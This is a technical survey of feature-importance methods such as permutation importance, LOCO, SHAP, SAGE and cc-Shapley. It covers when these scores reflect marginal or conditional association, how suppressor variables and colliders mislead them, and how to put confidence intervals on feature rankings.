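For permutation importance, suppose that the feature is independent of the outcome, and also independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome. It is then independent of everything else at once. Shuffling it breaks no relation, and the loss stays the same. Without the second condition the argument fails, as Ewald and colleagues show with a short example. Let Y and X1 be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let X2 = X1, and let the model be f(x) = x1 − x2. On real cases the model always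 predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its loss is 1. After a shuffle of X1, the average squared error is

Var(Y − X̃1 + X2) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

so X1 has a permutation importance of 2 although neither feature has anything to do with the outcome. Its conditional permutation importance is 0, because the only value of X1 that fits X2 is the one already there.

Requiring the features to be independent of each other is not enough, as the corridor light shows. Shuffling one switch makes half of a perfect model's predictions wrong and raises its squared error from 0 to 0.5. The switches are independent overall, but when the light is on they are always in opposite positions, which violates the condition in the table.

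### Associations that score zero

A zero score is weaker evidence than a nonzero one under squared loss, because the best prediction is then only an average. Suppose that

Y = X2 + X1·e

where e is standard normal noise and X1 is 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of X2 and e. The average outcome is x2 whichever value X1 takes, so the optimal model ignores X1. Every score in the table is therefore zero for X1 under squared loss. Yet X1 matters a good deal to the outcome: Y lies more than 3 away from X2 in 0.3% of cases when X1 = 1 and in 32% when X1 = 3. A treatment that helps some patients and harms others equally would have the same kind of effect.

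With cross-entropy loss and optimal models, LOCO (the increase in loss when a feature is left out) equals the conditional mutual information I(X_j; Y | X_−j), so it is zero only under the conditional null. In practice, the model has to predict the spread of the outcome as well as its average, which most regression software does not do by default. No choice of loss helps if the model missed the association, because a feature that the model ignores has a permutation importance of zero however strongly it is associated with the outcome.

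### Which association permutation importance reflects

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the usual reading of the table's first row, that permutation importance is a measure of marginal association. They calculate the score for the true regression function instead of a fitted model. They also assume that noise is additive and independent of the features, and that no feature is an exact function of the others. With squared loss the score then becomes

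E[(m(X) − m(X̃_j, X_−j))²]

This is zero only if replacing the feature never changes m, which under their assumptions is equivalent to the conditional null. For an ideal model, then, permutation importance detects conditional association. A noisy copy of the only relevant feature scores zero despite its marginal association, and each light switch scores above zero even though it has no marginal association. They also prove that, under the conditions Ewald and colleagues use to infer no marginal association from a zero score, a zero score also rules out conditional association.

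Both sets of theorems are correct, since the example with x1 − x2 relies on the exact redundancy that Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude. Their result also requires that every shuffled case could occur, because the average outcome for an impossible case, such as a pregnant man, is undefined. When features are strongly dependent, shuffling can create such cases. A fitted model's predictions for them can be anything, and the score is calculated from those predictions.

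The better a model learns to ignore conditionally null features, the less this matters. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with ten correlated features, five of which affected the outcome, and fitted gradient boosting, a method that builds many small trees in sequence. Permutation importance, LOCO and conditional permutation importance were all close to zero for the irrelevant feature they display. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), the permutation importance of a conditionally null feature shrank toward zero as the sample grew, across a wide range of standard learners and with correlations of up to 0.9. That paper still recommends conditional redrawing for real data, where samples are finite. This is sensible advice because Hooker and Mentch found that random forests came to depend on an irrelevant feature in regions without data.

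Reyero Lobo and colleagues also reanalyzed the bicycle records. Permutation importance for a boosted model gave the year a score of about zero, while SAGE and the single-feature gain did not. They conclude that the records do not support Ewald and colleagues' warning. This comparison is only weak evidence, because nobody knows the true role of the year in these rentals. They found the same pattern after adding an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect, which is stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

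### A simulation with five features

Ewald and colleagues tested their rules on 10,000 simulated cases. X1, X3 and X5 were independent and standard normal. X2 was X1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, X4 was X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome was

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise

with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. X1 and X2 are unrelated to the outcome, while X3, X4 and X5 each have a marginal association with it. They trained a linear regression with all pairwise products and a random forest on 70% of the cases, and computed the scores on the rest. Both models explained more than 99% of the variance.

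The gain from a single feature correctly picked out X3, X4 and X5. Permutation importance picked out X4 and X5 but missed X3, so it failed as a measure of marginal association. Reyero Lobo and colleagues' theorem predicts this miss, since X3 adds nothing once X4 is known.

Permutation importance also flagged X1 and X2 for the linear regression, whose fitted equation contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. Because X1 and X2 are almost identical, these terms nearly cancel on real cases and barely affect its predictions. The data therefore barely constrain the two coefficients. With 7,000 training cases, the standard error of either one is about 0.1/(√7,000 × 0.001), or 1.2. Shuffling X1 undoes the cancellation and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the loss, compared with about 4 for X5. Near redundancy thus caused the same problem as in the x1 − x2 example, even in an ordinary regression with a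 nearly perfect fit.

Ewald and colleagues report that LOCO and conditional permutation importance correctly identified X5 as the only feature with a conditional association. By their own equations, X4 has one as well. A model without X4 can use X3 in its place, but it misses the noise in X4, which the outcome equation multiplies by 1 + X5. The loss therefore rises by

0.1² × E[(1 + X5)²] = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02

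For X5, the same calculation gives E[(1 + X4)²] = 2.01. The chart scales the largest score to 1, so the bar for X4 would be about 0.01 high and look like zero.

Noise alone gives a squared error of 0.01, so dropping X4 triples the best model's error to 0.03. The association is not negligible by that standard, but a chart that compares features with each other doesn't show this. A reader who mistook X4's short bar for a zero would wrongly accept the conditional null.

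### Why Shapley values test no single null

With twelve features, each feature has 2,048 possible sets of companions, and for each set there is a null under which the feature adds nothing to that set. The marginal null belongs to the empty set and the conditional null to the full one. For a model that is optimal for cross-entropy, Ewald and colleagues write the SAGE value as a weighted sum over all of them:

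φ_j = Σ_S w_S · I(X_j; Y | X_S)

The weights w_S are the Shapley weights, and no term can be negative. The sum is therefore zero only if all 2,048 nulls are true. A positive sum means that at least one null is false, but not which one, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own or whether it adds anything to the others.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 influences the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise of variance 1, so X1, X2 and X3 on their own explain variances of 1, 2 and 3. Once X3 is known, the other two add nothing. The variables can be added in six orders. X1 contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/6. X2 contributes 2 when it comes first, 1 when it follows X1 alone, and 0 after X3, an average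 of 5/6. X3 averages 11/6. LOCO gives X1 and X2 a score of 0 and X3 a score of 1. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues on chains of this kind, SAGE did worse than every other method they compared, because it gave credit to the early variables.

Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average with the minimum. Their score is zero if the feature adds nothing to at least one set of other features. This matches the conditional null as long as a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. The light switches violate that condition because each is useless alone but decisive in combination. Suppressors also violate it, since they are unrelated to the outcome on their own but improve prediction by removing noise from another feature. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, the minimum was zero for every feature when the outcome depended only on interactions.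 It was also zero for all 300 molecular features in data on 461 breast tumors, where most features were closely correlated with another.

Some researchers want correlated features to share credit. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) requires a zero score only for a feature that leaves the average outcome unchanged and is independent of all the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues require a zero score whenever the conditional null holds, but they accept that the right treatment of correlated features depends on the purpose. In their example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of a house's price. An analyst looking for unique information may want to discount both, while one who only wants useful predictors may not.

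Mean absolute SHAP values are computed without using the outcomes, so they can give direct evidence only about the functional null, that the model does not depend on the feature. Even for that null, a zero can be misleading. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature, even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. The paper uses the common version of SHAP that fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

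A small version of the ring shows how this happens. Two features take values from 1 to 4, and only eight pairs occur, all equally often: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,4), (4,4) and (4,1). For these pairs the model predicts −1 if x1 is odd and +1 if it is even, so it depends on x1 alone. For the eight pairs that never occur, it predicts +3 if x1 is odd and −3 if it is even. For the pair (1,1), the prediction is −1. If x1 comes first, filling in x2 at random gives an average of (−1 − 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1. The overall average is 0, so x1 contributes +1. If x2 comes first, the average stays at 0, and x1 then contributes −1. The SHAP value of x1 is the average of these two contributions, 0. By symmetry it is 0 for all eight pairs, and all the credit goes to x2.

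Such functions are contrived, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed an optimization program to find theirs. But the example shows that a model can use a feature even if the feature's SHAP values are all zero on the data. They prove that the model does ignore a feature if its SHAP values are zero for every combination of values that the features can take individually, including combinations that never occur together. In practice, they propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. In the small ring, this raises the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 from 0 to 1.

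## High rank for features unrelated to the outcome

A feature can also score well without any marginal association with the outcome, as the two corridor light switches do. Suppressors do so differently, by removing noise from another feature.

### Breakfast before a glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test despite being told not to. The measured glucose G follows

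G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast and Y is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. In the example, 15% of people have diabetes, C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. C is independent of Y, so people with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts.

Suppose an analyst predicts Y from G and C with the best linear equation. The variance of Y is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and the other quantities needed are

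- Var(G) = 0.4² × 625 + 40² × 0.1275 + 100 = 404
- Var(C) = 625
- Cov(G, C) = 0.4 × 625 = 250
- Cov(G, Y) = 40 × 0.1275 = 5.1
- Cov(C, Y) = 0

The least-squares weights are then

w_G = 625 × 5.1 / (404 × 625 − 250²) = 0.0168

w_C = −250 × 5.1 / (404 × 625 − 250²) = −0.0067

The second weight is −0.4 times the first, so the equation subtracts from the glucose reading exactly the part that came from breakfast.

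Permutation importance, which is 2β²·Var(X_j) for such an equation, is 0.227 for glucose and 0.056 for carbohydrates. LOCO gives 0.086 and 0.021. Under both methods, carbohydrate intake scores about a quarter as much as glucose, although on its own it predicts diabetes no better than a constant. These scores are computed from the true distribution, so they contain no estimation error. The rule for reading permutation importance as marginal association does not apply here because the independence it requires is missing. Among people without diabetes, those who ate more carbohydrates have higher glucose.

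Carbohydrate intake at breakfast becomes informative about diabetes once glucose is known, because glucose is a collider, a common effect of both. Two patients with a glucose of 130 each have an 18% chance of diabetes, based on that reading alone. If one of them had a carbohydrate intake of 40, breakfast explains little of the reading, and the chance rises to 87%. The other's chance falls to 1% if their intake was 80, because breakfast then explains most of the reading. Among people with the same glucose, higher carbohydrate intake is therefore associated with less diabetes.

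Shapley values include this comparison. Martin and Haufe apply them to the chance of disease itself. For the second patient, learning the carbohydrate intake before glucose doesn't change the chance, while learning it after glucose lowers the chance by 17 percentage points, so the Shapley value of carbohydrate intake is about −8 points. Someone who sees negative values for large breakfasts might conclude that eating them protects against diabetes.

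### A suppressor in first place

In the best linear equation with one informative feature and one suppressor, the suppressor's permutation importance and LOCO score are each r² times the informative feature's, where r is the correlation between the two features. In the breakfast example, r² is 250²/(404 × 625), or about 0.25. Because r² is less than 1, the suppressor can't outrank the informative feature in such a pair, but it can rank first when several informative features need the same correction.

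Suppose that two blood markers both respond to a disease Y and to a disturbance D, and that the analyst also measures D:

X1 = Y + D + e1, X2 = Y + D + e2, X3 = D

Now let Y be the severity of the disease, and let Y, D, e1 and e2 be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The best prediction of Y is (x1 + x2 − 2·x3)/3. The weight on X3 is twice as large in absolute value as the weight on either marker because X3 is subtracted once from each marker to remove D.

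| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| LOCO | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| SAGE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

X3, the feature with no relation to the disease, ranks first under permutation importance and LOCO. The LOCO ranking is correct about prediction, because removing X3, the measurement of D, worsens prediction more than removing either marker. SAGE ranks X3 last because it also counts the case where X3 is added before the other features and explains nothing.

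### Classifier weights in brain imaging

The problem became prominent in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to tell from brain recordings which of two conditions a person is in, such as imagining moving the left or the right hand. They often then plot the classifier's weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

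In one of their examples, the average signal in channel 1 differs between the conditions, while channel 2 has the same average in both but shares noise with channel 1. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92, but it has to give channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. That ratio depends partly on the units, because channel 2 varies much less. With the variances in the example, channel 2's permutation importance would be only 18% of channel 1's. Channel 2 still has some importance by either measure, and a map of raw weights would show it with the larger weight.

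For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. If the model has a single output, this is simply the covariance of each feature with that output. In the breakfast example, the covariance for carbohydrates is

0.0168 × 250 − 0.0067 × 625 = 0

before rounding, while glucose gets 5.1. These are also the covariances of the two features with diabetes itself. The two always agree for a least-squares fit, so the pattern amounts to an analysis of one feature at a time.

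They tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with the signal in some channels and appeared alone in others. The classifier weights correlated with the true signal map at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the constraint used, and the patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. Large weights on the distractor-only channels recurred across data sets, so a significance test on the weights would not have removed them. The plain covariance of each channel with the condition recovered the map as well as the patterns did, without any classifier. Researchers have since used the conversion on real recordings. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity* applied it to find which cortical areas contributed to the classifiers' decisions.

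It is less clear how often suppressors rank at the top of a real map. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels. They trained two kinds of linear classifier on these data. Channels without the signal seldom appeared among the ten highest-ranked, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many channels. Tests of one channel at a time also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

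In the first simulation, the distractor made up 60% of the data, while in the second the only noise was the background activity of one patient's brain. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that a researcher can't easily tell which situation a real data set resembles. Their results are a good reason not to dismiss every weight map, but they don't show that a particular map can be trusted.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

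Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores of many methods exactly (XAI stands for explainable AI). Their problem has two equally common classes, an informative feature x1 and a suppressor x2 whose noise has a correlation of c with that of x1. The best linear classifier gives x2 a weight proportional to −c·s1/s2, where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise. Whenever c is not zero, the following all credit the suppressor:

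- the model's weights
- permutation importance
- partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature changes and the others keep their overall distribution
- SHAP, whether or not it treats the features as independent
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction
- integrated gradients, which add up the model's slopes between a reference case and the case in question
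- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that flips a decision

Four methods give the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. One is the activation pattern. Two others, M-plots and a score called FIRM, track how the average prediction varies with a feature among real cases, where correlated features vary along with it. The fourth is a Shapley value based on explained variance, when it is computed with the full model's weights. Refitting the model for each subset of features instead gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

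Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the methods' use of the data's correlation structure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of SHAP that respects correlations also uses this structure and doesn't produce zeros. A better explanation is that the four successful methods relate each feature separately to the outcome or the prediction. They don't measure what a feature adds once another is known, which is the only way a suppressor improves prediction.

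Some of the same researchers built a benchmark for a harder problem in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023). They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The two classes differed in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class covered the upper left and upper right corners. A linear classifier reached nearly perfect accuracy when the signal was strong.

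They then measured how often a pixel associated with the class scored higher than an unassociated one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance and LIME leveled off at around 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Permutation importance even scored the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, much higher than the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

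The comparison somewhat favors the methods that scored best. The researchers defined the correct answer as marginal association, which the activation pattern estimates in this linear setting. Permutation importance also gives many pixels a score near zero, which the measure penalizes, although a second measure that penalizes this less produced a similar order. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a permutation ranking can be a poor guide to marginal association, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong about which pixels the classifier needs.

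### Should importance require association?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property:

feature j has a nonzero score ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a good method, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would also satisfy it.

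One argument against giving high importance scores to features unrelated to the outcome is based on how people use the scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age can rank high. A scientist looking for new risk factors might then pursue age, and a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant might reject a sound model. The score also doesn't help someone who wants to prevent the disease, because age has no bearing on it. In a hiring model, a nonzero weight on sex could mean that the model uses a link between sex and job performance. It could also mean that the model removes an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another feature, in which case its output may be independent of sex.

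The opposing view is that the score is right and the reader has misunderstood it. A suppressor's conditional association with the outcome is a real property of the population, and LOCO is meant to detect it. In the breakfast example, leaving out carbohydrate intake raises the squared error from 0.042 to 0.063, which would matter to a clinic deciding whether to ask patients about breakfast. Wilming and colleagues accept in their benchmark paper that suppressors carry conditional information, but say that it can be of little practical interest and needs a different interpretation.

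In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) define a feature as relevant for decoding a condition if the two are conditionally associated. A brain signal can meet this definition without responding to a stimulus if it affects another signal that does respond. They keep the conditional result but compare it with the marginal one. In an experiment where people either rested or planned a reaching movement, rhythms in some higher brain areas varied with the instruction but gave no further information about it once other brain signals were known. Weichwald and colleagues concluded that these areas responded only indirectly. This conclusion requires both analyses and the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure.

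Many readers take a ranking as a list of markers or risk factors, and a score used that way should require association with the outcome. That requirement is too strict as a general definition of importance. It would give no credit to the corridor light switches, even though they alone determine the light. For most purposes, reporting a marginal and a conditional score side by side is more informative. Carbohydrate intake would then have a marginal score of zero and a positive conditional score, so readers would know to look for a feature that it corrects.

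### Scoring features one at a time

The simplest way to keep suppressors out of a ranking is to score each feature on its own, for instance by how far the average outcome given that feature departs from the overall average:

E[Y | X_j] − E[Y]

For linear models, the activation pattern is always zero for a feature that is independent of the outcome. Haufe and colleagues point to newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, that extend the activation pattern to nonlinear models.

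However, single-feature scores miss information that exists only in combinations of features. Each light switch, for example, scores zero. Martin and Haufe make the same objection, but their example doesn't support it. In their example, the outcome is the product of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average outcome is 0.5 when the first feature is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so that feature is associated with the outcome on its own. The objection is still correct, and it matters for images. Wilming and colleagues note that when objects of every class can appear in the same places, single pixels may look alike across classes, and the distinguishing information may lie in how the pixels depend on each other.

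No analysis of the data alone can always separate a suppressor from a feature that matters in combination. Suppose Y is one bit of a secret message, X2 is a random key bit, and X1 is the encrypted bit, which is 1 when exactly one of the other two is 1. The key is unrelated to the message but is needed to decrypt it, so the key is a suppressor. These three bits have the same joint distribution as the light and its two switches, but the switches cause the light, whereas the message and the key cause the encrypted bit.

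### Setting the other features instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe's remedy uses this causal knowledge. Their cc-Shapley value (cc stands for causal context) keeps the usual Shapley weights but changes how a feature's contribution is calculated. When feature j joins a set S of other features, it earns

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The other features are set by intervention, while feature j is only observed. Setting a collider cuts it off from its causes, so it can no longer create an association between those causes. Feature j has to remain observed because many useful features are effects of the outcome. For example, setting a patient's glucose would not change whether the patient has diabetes, so Shapley values that intervene on every feature can give glucose zero credit.

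For the patient with a glucose of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 80, the ordinary Shapley values are about −6 percentage points for glucose and −8 for carbohydrates, which add up to the drop from the average risk of 15% to this patient's 1%. The cc-Shapley values are −6 for glucose and 0 for carbohydrates, because once someone has set the glucose level, carbohydrate intake is uninformative about diabetes. The cc-Shapley values don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating feature j differently from the rest.

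They prove that a feature gets a score of zero whenever the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, has no open path between the feature and the outcome. This is slightly different from requiring a statistical association. Each light switch is independent of the light but gets plus or minus 0.25, because an arrow leads from the switch to the light. The key bit gets zero. The two data sets are identical, and their scores differ, as they should, only because the analyst supplied different graphs.

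Collider effects can also reverse the sign of an informative feature's Shapley value. In a second simulated example, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective because it is another possible explanation for high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values showed the positive relation.

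The one test on real measurements used published data on eight proteins in cells, with each concentration sorted into three levels. The task was to predict the level of the protein PKA. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive relation to PKA. Its cc-Shapley values were also slightly positive, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative. For another protein, P38, the ordinary Shapley values were negative in many cases where its level was high, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the single-feature result. A third protein, Jnk, had similar results under all three methods.

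This result shows that the correction makes a difference outside invented examples, but it is weak evidence that the corrected values are right. Martin and Haufe took the graph from earlier research, fitted a model of each protein given its causes, and calculated both sets of values on data simulated from those models. Nobody knows the true importance of these proteins, so they mainly compared the values with the single-feature score, which is incomplete.

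The method also requires the correct causal graph, with no hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. An algorithm can sometimes recover the graph from data, for example when all relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Martin and Haufe used such an algorithm on 3,000 simulated systems of this kind, but they say that finding a valid graph is generally difficult and often takes expert knowledge.

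## How far the order of a ranking can be trusted

The worked examples so far used known distributions, so their scores had no estimation error. Scores from real data have some, and a small error can change the order. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) demonstrate this in *Confident Feature Ranking* with bicycle rental records. They trained one boosted tree model and ranked its features by mean absolute SHAP value on each of 1,000 random samples of 50 records. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%. The two rankings placed the month and the working-day indicator differently, even though the model never changed.

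An order can change for four reasons:

- The scoring method uses random draws, such as the shuffles in permutation importance or the subsets that software samples for Shapley values.
- The analyst scores the model on a limited number of test cases.
- The learner saw one training sample, and another sample would have produced another model.
- Several models may be about equally accurate, and the analyst picked one of them.

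More computation can remove the first source of instability but not the other three. A confidence statement about a rank covers only the sources that the analyst let vary when calculating it.

### Comparing features two at a time

Neuhof and Benjamini treat a feature's score as an average of repeated measurements. For SHAP, each test case supplies one measurement per feature. For every pair of features they run two one-sided tests, one for each possible order. The test statistic uses the differences between the two features' values in the same case:

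t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s_d its standard deviation and n the number of cases. Twelve features require 132 such tests, so a 5% error rate in each would make some false conclusions likely. Holm's procedure, one of the paper's two corrections, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/132, the next with 0.05/131, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the probability of any false conclusion to 5%.

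Each successful test places one feature above another. With rank 1 as the most important of p features, these results combine into bounds on every rank:

best possible rank = 1 + number of features shown to score higher

worst possible rank = p − number of features shown to score lower

Suppose that on 100 days the mean absolute SHAP values are 900 rentals for temperature, 400 for humidity, 350 for season and 150 for wind speed. Suppose the daily differences between two features have a standard deviation of 1,000 for pairs that include temperature and 500 for the other pairs. The t statistics for five of the six pairs are between 4.0 and 7.5, with p-values below 0.0001. For the sixth pair, humidity and season, t is 50/(500/10) = 1.0 and the p-value is 0.16. Temperature therefore has rank 1 and wind speed rank 4, while humidity and season could each have rank 2 or 3.

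The probability that all the intervals contain the true ranks is at least 95%, because an interval can miss a true rank only if at least one pairwise conclusion is false, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore pick out the top features after seeing the results. Her candidates for the top two are all the features whose intervals include rank 1 or 2, here three features. The probability that such a list contains the true top two is at least 95%.

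Comparing two features' scores within each case matters because separate error bars can mislead. For example, two features might have average scores of 10 and 9 over 400 cases, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their 95% intervals, about 9 to 11 and 8 to 10, overlap. But if the two features' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across cases, the standard deviation of the difference is √(100 + 100 − 180) ≈ 4.5. This gives a t statistic of about 4.5, so the order is quite certain.

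In simulations with 10 to 50 features, the intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was only 90%. The method is therefore more cautious than necessary and fails to order some pairs that the data could separate. A simpler approach, which resamples the scores and takes the range of each rank, fell short of 90% in some conditions. Neuhof and Benjamini also warn that their guarantee can fail when a few cases have extremely large scores. In one data set with 118 features, 31 were unused and scored exactly zero, so the interval for each of them spanned all 31 bottom ranks.

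The uncertainty that the intervals cover depends on what counts as one measurement. With permutation importance, if one measurement is the result of shuffling a feature's values once across the whole test set, the intervals reflect only the randomness of the shuffling. Enough shuffles will then make them narrow, even if the test set has 50 cases. If one measurement is the result for one test case, averaged over shuffles, the intervals also cover the choice of test cases.

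A measurement can also be the complete set of scores from one retrained model, so that the uncertainty in the ranks includes the effect of changing the training data. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with random forests that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, each trained on 3,000 cases. The forests had similar accuracy (0.883 ± 0.005), but with ten of them many ranks remained uncertain. Forty forests gave narrower intervals. The training sets overlapped because they were resamples of one collection of records. Training more forests this way gives a more exact ranking for that collection, but it can't show how much the ranking would change with newly collected records.

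### Verifying only the top ranks

Often only the first few ranks matter. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranks from the top down and stop at the first one they cannot verify. Their experiments concern the random sampling in SHAP and LIME, which can change the order of features when the same prediction is explained again.

The procedure verifies the top feature only if it beats every rival. If some rival is truly better, a mistake requires a false result in the test against that particular rival, which has a probability of at most 5%. The procedure therefore needs no correction for the number of rivals, unlike Holm's. It does allow for the fact that the analyst chose the winner after seeing the scores. When the runner-up is the strongest rival, the condition for verifying the winner at the 5% level is

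(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) > 1.96

where φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two estimated scores and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors. Without the allowance, the threshold would be 1.64. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.02 from 100 random draws. The ratio is 1.77, so the winner remains unverified. About 123 draws per feature would be enough if the estimates stayed the same. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same calculation would give about 3,070.

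The researchers tested the procedure on neural networks for five data sets. They explained 30 predictions per data set, 50 times each, and counted how often a verified ranking or top-five set was wrong. The highest error rate for any prediction was 4% at a limit of 5%, 8% at a limit of 10%, and 12% at a limit of 20%. Runs that verified nothing counted as free of error, which helped keep these rates low. On a data set of German credit applicants, the procedure could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions at the 5% limit. At the 20% limit, the median number of verified ranks was two.

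An analyst can't keep drawing until the test succeeds, because every additional test is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. The first is a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks, but it could verify the order of the top five features in only one of ten combinations of data set and error limit. The second discards the draws for the two features that the test could not separate, estimates how many new draws it needs, and tests again. In the experiments, its highest error rates were exactly 10% and 20% at error limits of 10% and 20%. Fresh draws make each test valid by itself, but they don't limit the error over many attempts. If two features truly tie, five independent attempts at the 10% limit would declare a false winner 41% of the time. The second method's good experimental results therefore depend on it needing few attempts.

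In principle, the same tests can also account for uncertainty from the choice of test cases when a score, such as LOCO, averages over them. But the tests assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with known variances. Scores from the same test cases are usually correlated, and a negative correlation makes the difference between two scores more variable than the tests assume. In the researchers' experiments with a version of SHAP that uses the same random draws for all its estimates, the error rates stayed within the limits.

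### Many small models instead of one

Both methods start from existing scores, whereas Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, change how the ranking is produced. Their algorithm, RAMPART, repeatedly draws a small random subset of both the cases and the features, trains a model on it and ranks the features in that subset. It averages each feature's ranks over thousands of subsets, discards the lower half of the features and repeats the process with the rest, so most of the computing goes to features that could rank near the top. Because each small model is trained on different cases, the averaging also reduces variation due to the training data.

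They prove that the algorithm puts the top k features in the correct order with high probability, given enough subsets and four assumptions:

- The top k features have no ties.
- When two features appear in the same subset, the better one ranks higher more than half the time.
- The better feature also has the better average rank across subsets that contain only one of the two.
- Correct orderings have wider margins on average than incorrect ones.

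The theorem depends mainly on the second assumption. The probability in that assumption refers to random subsets of the data at hand, so the assumption holds only if these data favor the correct order. If the sample favors the wrong order, drawing more subsets will only confirm the mistake. The theorem is therefore mainly about whether the algorithm has done enough computing, and it gives no confidence interval for a rank.

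The simulations are stronger evidence for the method. The researchers generated data with 500 features, ten of which affected the outcome, with evenly spaced coefficients. They repeated each setting 100 times. RAMPART recovered the order of the top ten more accurately than SHAP, permutation importance or the learner's own scores. The improvement was largest when the coefficients were well separated and when features were correlated.

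RAMPART and the other methods also ranked 1,104 genes by how well their activity predicted the response of 259 cancer cell lines to a drug. All of RAMPART's top ten genes had some published connection to the drug's mechanism or to related cancers. That is weak evidence for the ranking, because many of the other genes probably have such a connection too. A statistical check found two biological processes overrepresented among RAMPART's top ten genes and none among the top ten of the other methods. This result is more informative, but it doesn't test the order of the genes.

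### Intervals for the true regression function

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address the test cases and the training data together. They estimate the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value of the true regression function, E[Y | X = x], rather than of a fitted model. If an analyst substitutes a fitted model for the true function, the model's errors directly affect the score. An ordinary confidence interval would then be valid only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible.

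The remedy is to add correction terms, one of which uses the model's prediction errors on new cases. These terms cancel the main effect of the model's mistakes and leave only products of small errors. For mean squared SHAP values, the error in the estimated SHAP values then only has to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), with similar conditions on the other estimates. With 10,000 cases, 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so this is much easier to meet than a requirement based on 1/√n. Mean absolute SHAP values need one more step, because the absolute value has a corner at zero, where the corrections don't work. The researchers replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ|·tanh(β|φ|) and let β grow with the sample size, so that the difference between the two functions disappears.

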